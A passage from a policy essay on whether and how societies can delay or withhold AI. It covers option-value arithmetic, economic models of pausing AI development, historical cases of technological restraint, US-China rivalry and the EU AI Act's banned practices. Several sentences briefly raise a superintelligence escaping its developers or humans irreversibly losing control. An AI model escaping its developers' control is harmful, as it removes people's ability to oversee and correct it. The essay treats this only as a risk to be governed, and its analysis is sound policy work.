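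Fisher's derivation of quasi-option value counts only average benefits, so it holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk. A person who finds the precautionary principle too cautious can therefore still have a reason to wait. Economists also used the term "option value" for an older concept that depended on risk aversion and could be positive or negative, whereas quasi-option value is never negative.

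### A worked example

Suppose that a government must decide whether to allow the release of a class of AI systems. The class is worth +100 to society if it is benign and −500 if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 10 percent. Refusing it is worth 0, and nobody can undo a release. These numbers are invented. Releasing now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

If the choice is now or never, the government should release.

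Now let the government wait a year. The delay costs a fifth of the benefit, so a benign class is worth only 80, but by the end of the year tests reveal the truth. The government releases the class if it is benign and refuses it otherwise, which is worth

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72.

Waiting is better by 32, although the year made no system any safer. If nobody learned anything during the year, the government would still release the class, and waiting would be worth 72 − 50 = 22. The quasi-option value, the part of the 72 that comes from learning, is therefore 72 − 22 = 50. This equals the expected harm (0.1 × 500) that the government avoids because it can refuse.

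Real tests miss things, so suppose they catch a harmful class with probability *s* and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 22 + 50*s*, compared with 40 for releasing now, so waiting is better only if *s* is above 0.36. It would be better with tests that catch half of the harmful cases, when it is worth 47, but not with tests that catch only a third.

Refusal can also become impossible during the year, for example because others copy the system or come to depend on it. If the tests are perfect but the probability of losing the option to refuse is *q*, waiting is worth 72 − 50*q*, which is better than deciding now only if *q* is below 0.64.

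If the loss of the power to refuse is independent of what the tests find, waiting is worth 22 + 50*s*(1 − *q*), where *s* is the share of harmful cases the tests catch and *q* is the chance of losing that power. Waiting is still better than releasing at once if the tests catch 70 percent of harmful cases and refusal is secure, or if the tests are perfect and there is an even chance of losing the power to refuse. If the tests catch only 70 percent and there is also an even chance of losing that power, waiting is worth 39.5, slightly less than releasing at once.

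So delay is worthwhile in this example only if the government learns something and can still refuse release afterwards. If it funds no testing during a moratorium, or lets agencies sign contracts on the assumption that release will follow, it gives up benefits and gets little in return.

The same arithmetic counts against permanent refusal. If the chance of harm is 20 percent, releasing now is worth −20 and never releasing is worth 0, but waiting a year for perfect tests is worth 64. The argument therefore supports a moratorium, or a prohibition that lawmakers would actually reconsider when evidence arrives. But waiting has value only for people whose minds a test could change. Someone who opposes face recognition because it does more harm the better it works would refuse it whatever the results, so they would gain nothing from the year of testing.

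### The investment option of Dixit and Pindyck

Economists reached a similar idea by studying how firms invest. Pindyck (1990) observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms mostly cannot recover what they invest, but can postpone investing until they know more about prices and costs. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared this position to holding a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price.

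Fisher argued that the Dixit-Pindyck option value and quasi-option value were the same. Mensink and Requate replied in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* that his proof was flawed. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) distinguishes the two. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already postponed the decision. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone it, compared with the best now-or-never choice.

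In the example with a 10 percent risk, the quasi-option value is 72 − 22 = 50 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 72 − 40 = 32. The difference of 18 is the value a year's delay would lose if nobody learned anything (40 − 22). Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, show that the two values can be equal when even a decision-maker who ignored learning would wait. In the example, this happens at a risk of 20 percent, where both values are 64.

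A regulator who compares the quasi-option value alone with the value of releasing now may release too early. If tests catch half of the harmful cases, the quasi-option value is 25, which is less than the 40 from releasing now. Under Traeger's rule, the regulator first adds what a delayed release would be worth without learning, here 22. The total is 47, so waiting is better.

### Economic models of slowing AI

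Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption often fails for AI, because researchers learn much about models by training and using them. If nobody can learn without releasing the class of systems, *s* is zero and waiting is worth less than deciding now.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. The firm can never scale back down. Both scaling up and waiting reveal information, but scaling up risks spreading a harmful technology and waiting postpones the gains. The firm is less cautious than society because it either captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm, and the regulator does not know what the firm knows.

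Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose itself based on public information, and it revises the cap as information comes in. If the firm stops below the cap because it has private reasons for concern, its restraint also serves society, since the firm is less cautious than the regulator. Among policies with the best guaranteed result, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace partway through, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that restraint today "delivers the option value of halting tomorrow". The proof assumes that the regulator wants what society wants, and it leaves open where the limit should be and who should enforce it.

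They nevertheless judge that a 2023 open letter asking for a pause on "giant AI experiments" looks premature in hindsight. One reason they give is that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. But a good outcome is poor evidence about whether the gamble was wise. In the worked example, nine releases out of ten turn out well, and releasing at once is still the worse choice. Their other reason is stronger. People learned a great deal about the technology from continued scaling, including things they might not have learned during a pause.

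Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a pause reduces the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. A leading developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Operating the current model carries some danger each month, and each advance to a stronger model carries more. A pause removes the danger from advancing but not the danger from operating. If the developer afterwards resumes the path it was on, a short pause reduces the total danger, per month of pause, by about

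*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the proportion by which a month of safety research cuts later danger, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger of operating the current model. If the research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and the pause only adds exposure.

Gan takes the numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group describes an 18-month period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance to 40 percent. If safety research gets its usual share of computing power, a one-month pause loses its value shortly before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the period remains to protect.

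This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause just before deployment, but he expects safety research to speed up at that point. Gan assumes in the main scenario that safety research is equally productive throughout and that lessons from weak models are just as useful for strong ones. Gan also shows that a later pause can be better if either assumption fails.

Gan then supposes that a regulator promises to keep the danger below roughly 1 percent a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. No policy can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. If the developer spends a year entirely on safety research and then develops stronger models at the original pace, keeping both promises requires 69 percent of the assumed productivity. Computing power quadruples during that year, so work on stronger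 models then takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 percent, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. All these figures depend on the forecasters' guesses, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

The developer in Gan's model always finishes the run. Its pause makes the systems safer but does not help anyone decide whether to refuse them, so the benefit is not quasi-option value. The distinction matters when refusal is no longer possible. In the worked example, a year spent only finding out whether the class is harmful would then be wasted, but a year spent repairing the class could still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of harm from 10 percent to below about 6.9 percent.

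### Where the argument runs out

Delay can also do irreversible damage, since people may die waiting for a treatment and a rival may gain a permanent lead. The example assumes that a year's delay loses a fifth of the benefit. With perfect tests, waiting would still be better if the delay lost half the benefit (45 against 40), but not if it lost three-fifths. In Bostrom's model, an earlier launch is usually better when safety progress is very slow, because people keep dying while the risk hardly falls.

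*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats the losses from delay more fully, for models whose files a developer plans to publish. Its calculation counts a fixed loss for each year of waiting, plus the harm that accumulates before release. It also includes the option of giving selected defenders the model first, and the longer the delay, the more likely they are to have it in use before everyone else does. Such a delay can be worthwhile even if the developer never considers refusing to release the model, but it is worth less if the defenders are slow.

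The probabilities may also be unknowable, but the government does not need to know the exact risk. With perfect tests and the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better than releasing now whenever the chance of harm is above 3.8 percent. If the tests catch only half of the harmful cases, the threshold rises to 7.4 percent. Officials might agree on whether the risk from a face recognition system is above such a threshold. The method is harder to apply to superintelligence, because expert estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, nobody can measure how often tests miss a danger that has never occurred, and the −500 would have to represent the death of everyone.

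Arrow and Fisher's result also concerns a yes-or-no choice. When a government chooses how much of something to allow, the prospect of learning more may not be a reason to allow less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it is a reason in more of these situations than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

The option to refuse can become a pretext for carrying on. A developer can defend each new model by saying that it could always stop after the next one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, recommends small trials before large commitments in some conditions. But it repeats a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions is not automatically an option. An option requires a credible right to choose, a limit on what can go wrong in the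 meantime, and a real decision at the end. If the danger begins during training, a promise to test the model afterwards does not limit what can go wrong in the meantime.

A government that would release a system whatever the tests found is in the same position as one that cannot refuse. Its *q* is 1, and its year of waiting is worth 22. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because the tests would come back clean in nine cases out of ten, and a government willing to refuse would then release too. They could tell the two governments apart beforehand only if the government had said which results would make it refuse and had given the decision to someone with little to lose by refusing.

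## Whether a technology can be withheld at all

Waiting is worthwhile only for people who could still refuse at the end of it, and many who work on AI doubt that anyone can. In their view, a government that refuses a technology gives up the benefits and prevents nothing. This inevitability argument has three premises:

1. The technology is feasible.
2. Someone will gain by building it.
3. No one can stop everybody who might build it.

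If all three are true, the argument runs, refusal changes only who builds the technology.

City councils argue about systems that vendors already sell, so nobody doubts that those can be built. Whether people can build superintelligence is a forecast, and even if they can, the timing is not settled. Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, gives the example of penicillin in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind new technologies are weaker than people think. She also suspects that people dismiss any delay that cannot last forever. A refusal that delayed a dangerous system by 11 years would matter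 a great deal to the people alive in those years.

The premise about gain is open to question. Grace points out that a machine likely to destroy its maker is worth no more to the maker than one that nobody wants, so people have no deep economic incentive to build it. But builders can misjudge the danger. Suppose ten laboratories could build such a machine, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. With two laboratories it is 19 percent. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. One mistaken builder is enough to make the premise true, so a refusal is more secure while few organisations can build the machine.

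How much it matters that no one can stop everybody depends on the class of systems. Milwaukee's residents benefit from their police department's decision to give up face recognition even if every other city keeps it. By contrast, a superintelligence that escaped its developers could harm everyone, no matter where it was built. The inevitability argument is therefore a poor reason to reject a local ban on a use, but a much better reason to doubt a local ban on a system that would endanger people everywhere.

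### How the option closes

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, a society could easily change or stop it but does not yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have come to depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

The example from the economics of waiting shows what this dilemma does to a government. There, releasing at once was worth 40 and waiting a year was worth 22 + 50*s*(1 − *q*). Suppose the government could start its year of testing at one of three stages:

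| Stage | Harmful cases caught (*s*) | Chance of losing the power to refuse (*q*) | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 10% | 31 |
| Middle | 70% | 40% | 43 |
| Late | 95% | 90% | 27 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that there can be a moment worth waiting for, when people know more about a technology and it is not yet entrenched. There may be no such moment if dependence grows faster than knowledge. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and arrangements that they could correct cheaply later, and did not conclude that control was hopeless.

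Sunk investment removes the option of withholding a technology even for officials who reason well. Suppose a camera network costs $10 million to install and $1 million a year to run, and brings benefits, net of harms, worth $2 million a year. Over five years the benefits come to $10 million and the costs to $15 million, so a city should not build it. Once the network is installed, keeping it gains the city $1 million a year, so the same council should keep it, even if nobody has changed their mind about its value. Vendors who offer a free trial or pay for installation leave the city to decide only whether to keep the network.

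Users' dependence makes a system even harder to withdraw. Staff who have used it for years may no longer be able to do the work without it, and their employer may have stopped hiring people who can.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, closes the option of withholding the model, because nobody can recall them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. A government can still forbid companies to sell services based on such a model, which would stop most ordinary use but would not stop a determined person from running it on a suitable computer.

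Competition also discourages a company from stopping alone, because withdrawing a product would lose it customers to its rivals. Every company might therefore prefer a general halt and still carry on. Expectations can have the same effect. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. If each company invests because it expects the others to, the technology arrives when expected, which seems to confirm that it was inevitable.

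### What remains after withdrawal

Switching a system off does not restore the organisation that existed before it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the title phrase for the social and technical remnants that go on influencing decisions after a system's withdrawal. He distinguishes six kinds:

- lost trust in the institution;
- responsibility for the failure that nobody has accepted;
- skills that staff lost while relying on the system;
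- records that contain its errors;
- procedures that people designed around its outputs;
- continuing losses for the people it wronged.

His best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The debts and disruption that followed led youth-protection services to remove children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, well after the tax authority had stopped using the algorithm, and that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

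Frimpong's other case is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool was trained on a decade of mostly male hires and learned to mark down applications that contained the word "women's". Amazon dropped it, but no outsider knows whether recruiters went on judging applicants the way the tool had. Frimpong says that any such claim is an inference.

The injuries documented in the Dutch case outlasted the system, but clumsy human rules could also have caused them. Neither case shows that staff lost skills or that old procedures survived. Los Angeles is a better example of surviving procedures, if the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is right that the police dropped PredPol but kept mining the same data. Frimpong recommends a withdrawal checklist that includes preserving a record of the decisions the system influenced, repairing the harm and naming someone responsible. He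 expects organisations to adopt it only if regulators or buyers require it. A council could write those duties into the contract before buying, while the vendor still wants the sale.

### The record of restraint

Past cases of withholding a technology would be evidence that it can be done. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) presents the findings of Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher who has looked for such cases. He had about 160 candidate cases, though he said that many needed much further analysis.

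Some technologies have been withheld by accident, as when investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases were deliberate. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

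Grace lists technologies that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have, despite large rewards, because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. Restraint can be strong enough to do harm. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. AI Impacts has studied such cases as "resisted technological temptations". One is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to get results sooner. No country used one to speed up the first covid vaccines, although each month of the pandemic did enormous harm.

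#### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Human reproductive cloning would use a similar technique to produce a child with almost the same genes as somebody else. President Clinton barred federal money for it within weeks, and dozens of countries later prohibited it, including Britain in 2001. The United States never passed a federal ban. Governments couldn't agree on a treaty because France and Germany proposed to outlaw only reproductive cloning, while the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

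Almost 30 years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, nobody has presented credible evidence of a cloned child. Safety explains much of this. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and when a Chinese team cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, it implanted 79 embryos made from fetal cells to get two surviving infants. A doctor who tried to clone a person would risk causing many miscarriages, harming the children who were born, and losing their career. The market is also small, since most infertile couples have other ways to have a child.

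Grace thinks that cloning and genetic modification would make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them, even without an explicit agreement. She mentions the scientist in China who went to prison after editing the genes of babies. His case shows that a government may punish a breach even where it might hope for an advantage, but the rules did not prevent the births. Restraint on cloning could survive a similar breach, because one cloned child would not endanger the rest of the world.

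#### Blinding laser weapons

By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance. A Chinese company was advertising one in 1995, so rivals were ready to compete. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the matter in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a ban. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that forbids using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined. The US Army cancelled a laser it was about to produce, and there is no public record of any army using such weapons on a large scale since.

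The ban on blinding laser weapons took little away from armies. They kept devices that dazzle an enemy for a moment and lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, which remain lawful even if they blind someone by accident. Governments also acted before they had stockpiles to defend, and the injury horrified the public. The protocol withholds the weapons at the stage of deployment but does not forbid developing or making them, so a state that changed its mind could prepare to use them without breaking the rule.

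#### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a secret organisation that posed as a civilian one. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments had little inside knowledge of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

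The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet weapons program because it provided for no inspections, and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, so the convention still provides for none.

The United States has kept to its renunciation of biological weapons for 57 years. The weapons were unreliable on a battlefield, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them. Nixon's government also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer states could copy. These motives explain why the United States did not resume its programme after learning that the Soviet Union had cheated. A state can keep refusing a technology even when a rival cheats, if it would gain little by cheating too.

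#### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and most of life's key sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Viruses, predators and immune systems recognise other organisms partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics would probably have little effect on it.

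In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning against creating mirror organisms in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by hosts of a conference on the subject in Singapore, recounts that several members of the group had once regarded mirror organisms as a scientific goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. The group estimated that the ability to build one was at least a decade away, which gave governments time to act before anybody had a product or a laboratory to protect.

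Institutions have responded quickly to the prospect of mirror organisms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium. In July the US government went further when ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, issued its *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, including the creation of mirror organisms.

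That decision withholds funding but does not prohibit the work. CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules, notes that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. There is also no binding global prohibition. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, reports near-universal agreement that nobody should create mirror life, but finds that preventing it is harder than one might expect.

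One difficulty is deciding exactly what to withhold. Mirror molecules are useful as long as nobody assembles them into something that reproduces. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and their makers benefit from some of the same techniques that lead towards a mirror cell. Scientists disagree about how far short of a mirror cell research should stop. Meanwhile, research is getting closer to making one. In 2026 researchers in Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell, made of ordinary molecules, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations.

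Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that rules which adapt to evidence offer little protection against mirror life, because there may be no reliable warning before the first organism is created and no remedy afterwards. Mirror life would therefore be an important exception to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed for other technologies. Kalra and colleagues also advise the United States to promise never to build mirror life "even if other actors are suspected of pursuing it", since having its own organism would not make a rival's any less dangerous.

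The restraint has held for less than two years so far, and it covers something nobody can yet make. The serious test will come when a laboratory is close to making it.

### What the sample cannot show

Maas and Grace looked for cases of restraint, so their lists cannot show how often restraint happens. Measuring that would require a count of all the dangerous technologies that people could have built, including those they did build. The nuclear programmes come closest to such a count. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, about a quarter of the 31 to 38 that Maas counts as having pursued or considered them. That low share is impressive for such a valuable weapon, but stopping three-quarters of the candidates would not be good enough for a system that is dangerous if even one succeeds in building it.

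Some of the cases are also doubtful evidence that people can refuse a technology they want, because the technology may have lost to a better alternative. Maas's list includes Project West Ford, an American plan to improve radio communication by putting half a billion copper needles in orbit. The United States launched the needles in 1963 and dropped the project when communications satellites were already doing the job better. Maas also reports that Americans turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation.

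Cases of restraint are also easy to overlook, because cancelled weapons are less well known than those that were built. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas adds that historians may wrongly conclude that a technology people refused to build would never have worked.

The most serious limit is commercial. Nobody was earning much money from blinding lasers or cloned children, and mirror bacteria have almost no use. AI companies sell the systems they build on the way to more capable ones, so each system funds the next. Maas acknowledges that restraint was easier where a project needed years of work with no profitable product along the way, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it, and he finds these features weak or absent in AI. Nuclear power and the delayed vaccines are partial counterexamples, since they were plainly valuable. But countries that gave up nuclear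 power could burn coal or gas instead, and few of them feared that a neighbour's reactors would give it power over them.

Past cases show that people sometimes withhold a feasible technology. They are much stronger evidence that people can withhold a narrow use with an adequate substitute than that they can halt general-purpose AI. Even narrow refusals can be temporary, as the repeals of face recognition bans show.

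### Rivalry with China

Opponents of an American halt usually have China in mind. They expect whichever country leads in AI to gain large economic and military advantages, and China is close behind. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the United States is ahead but that China remains near enough to believe it can catch up. An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. Grace also records the writer Scott Alexander's objection that campaigns to slow AI would mostly restrain the United States and its more careful companies, leaving the reckless ones to decide how things turn out.

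The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then cheated on a vast scale through its Biopreparat program and kept most of the details secret for well over a decade. If China did the same under an AI treaty, the United States might not find out until it was too late to respond. On this view, even someone terrified of superintelligence should want the more cautious country to build it first.

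The argument depends on some quantities that its users seldom state. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if the United States builds the system, *b* the chance if China does, and *r* the chance that China builds it after an American refusal. Refusing lowers the risk of catastrophe if

*r* × *b* < *a*.

If *a* is 20 percent and *b* is 30 percent, refusal is safer as long as *r* is below two-thirds. If we also count a Chinese success without a catastrophe as a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, the limit falls to 45 percent. It falls further if we include the benefits Americans would have gained from their own success. Someone who is certain China will go ahead should reject a unilateral halt on these numbers.

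But *r* depends on what the United States does, because a follower can learn from the leader's published research and feels less pressure if the leader stops. Racing can also raise *a* by leaving less time for safety work. And if the danger is loss of control, China's leaders have the same reason as anyone else not to build the system. Grace observes that coordination does not always require a world government, since people often avoid something just because they understand it is bad for them. Her argument works only if both governments believe in the danger. It does not apply to systems that would obey their makers, such as tools for cyberattack, where a lead is an advantage.

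The advice on mirror life, to promise to refrain even if a rival cheats, makes sense for a technology that would harm whoever built it. Whether the same advice applies to superintelligence depends on whether anyone could control it. Americans who want to race to build superintelligence and those who want to stop disagree about China, but they disagree even more about whether it could be controlled.

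The two governments have so far avoided that question in their talks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The name can mislead because neither account proposes any limit on building superintelligence in the sense used here. McGuire thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow. Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times'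 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents came closer to withholding some AI systems when they met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent reported that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would rule out a narrow class of systems, defined by their use, as the laser protocol did. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xi said more generally that the countries should keep AI "under human control".

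Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but he also thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right about the chips, and the new limits work, the United States has more time to pause than the argument from rivalry allows. But China may be less far behind in models than in chips, and a pause would use up some of the American lead. The two governments' announced agreements contain no offer to halt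 anything, so they do not test the claim that China would refuse one.

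## Bans on particular uses of AI

Legislators have been more willing to ban particular uses of AI than to halt its development. A ban on one use does not depend on trusting a rival, and fewer people have a reason to oppose it because the same software remains available for other purposes. Such laws now cover products as different as police cameras and teddy bears, and some keep a class of systems out of use much more firmly than others.

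### The European Union's prohibited practices

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly sets rules for systems according to their risk, but Article 5 prohibits some practices outright. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains ten:

| Prohibited practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
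| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty | Only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Tools built for other purposes may stay on sale with adequate safeguards |
| Making child sexual abuse material | The same, plus lawful police work and safety testing |
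| Social scoring | Only if it leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling of lawfully acquired data; some police uses |
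| Live face recognition, or similar identification at a distance, by police in public places | Three purposes, with prior approval |

Most of these prohibitions apply to selling a system as well as using it. The ban on live face recognition applies only to use, so a European company may still develop and sell the software. The ban also applies only to law enforcement. A shop that scans its customers' faces has to comply with data protection law instead.

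The police may identify people live for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in a serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. An annex lists 16 kinds of offence, from terrorism and murder to environmental crime.

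A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start first and ask within 24 hours, but if the request is refused they must stop at once and delete the data. The ban remains complete in each country until its parliament passes a law allowing the police to use any of these exceptions, and that law may permit fewer purposes than the Act does.

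Enforcement is less certain. A company that breaks a prohibition can owe up to the higher of €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million that sold an app for undressing people in photographs could owe at most €350,000. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies, so a police force that ran live face recognition unlawfully might pay nothing.

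The original prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and the penalties six months later. No fine under Article 5 seems to have been published so far. An earlier case shows one difficulty with enforcement. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority used privacy law to fine the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face database from scraped photographs, which Article 5 now also forbids. Clearview, which had no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

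### How the list grows

The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, contained four prohibitions. A working paper from the Council of the EU described three as absolute: harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities. The fourth was live identification by police. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that EU data protection bodies and campaign groups pressed for more prohibitions during the negotiations, and the final Act contained eight.

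Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of banned uses in Article 5 needs amending and to report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission may add uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems, or remove them, unless Parliament or the Council objects, but it can't amend Article 5 itself. Extending or repealing a ban requires a new law. This slows the response to new dangers, but it also prevents the Commission from quietly shortening the list of bans under pressure from industry.

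The EU has already changed the list once, in July 2026, when it adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law was meant mainly to reduce the burden of complying with the Act, but it also added the bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the "deployment and widespread use" of systems that make such material as the reason. The legislature therefore considered refusal only after the products had spread and people had been hurt, which was poor timing. Once it began, it acted quickly. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members voted for their first amendments in March and for the agreed text in June.

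A company can break the new rules in two ways. It may sell a system intended to make the forbidden material, and the law bans such systems outright. Or it may sell a general image generator that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make that material, without adequate safeguards. In the second case, the company can keep selling the generator if it adds measures, such as filters and abuse detection, that match the state of the art. This is a sensible approach because it is hard to define which general-purpose models to ban, and a ban on every model able to produce a nude would remove most image generators. But it has the same weakness as reform, since somebody must decide how much protection is adequate, and the standard will follow whatever the industry can currently do.

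The rule for users also has a gap, because it applies to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use AI in a personal, non-professional way. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home does not breach Article 5, though he may well commit a crime under national law. The ban targets the supply of tools, so its success will depend on whether regulators can reach small app makers abroad.

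### Whether the list legitimises the rest

The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act would have let companies use emotion recognition as long as they told people about it and protected their data. According to Sharma, critics warned that this risked legitimising a practice with almost no scientific basis. They won a ban on its use at work and in education, but not elsewhere. The Act also does not ban software that forecasts crime by place or systems that claim to detect gender identity.

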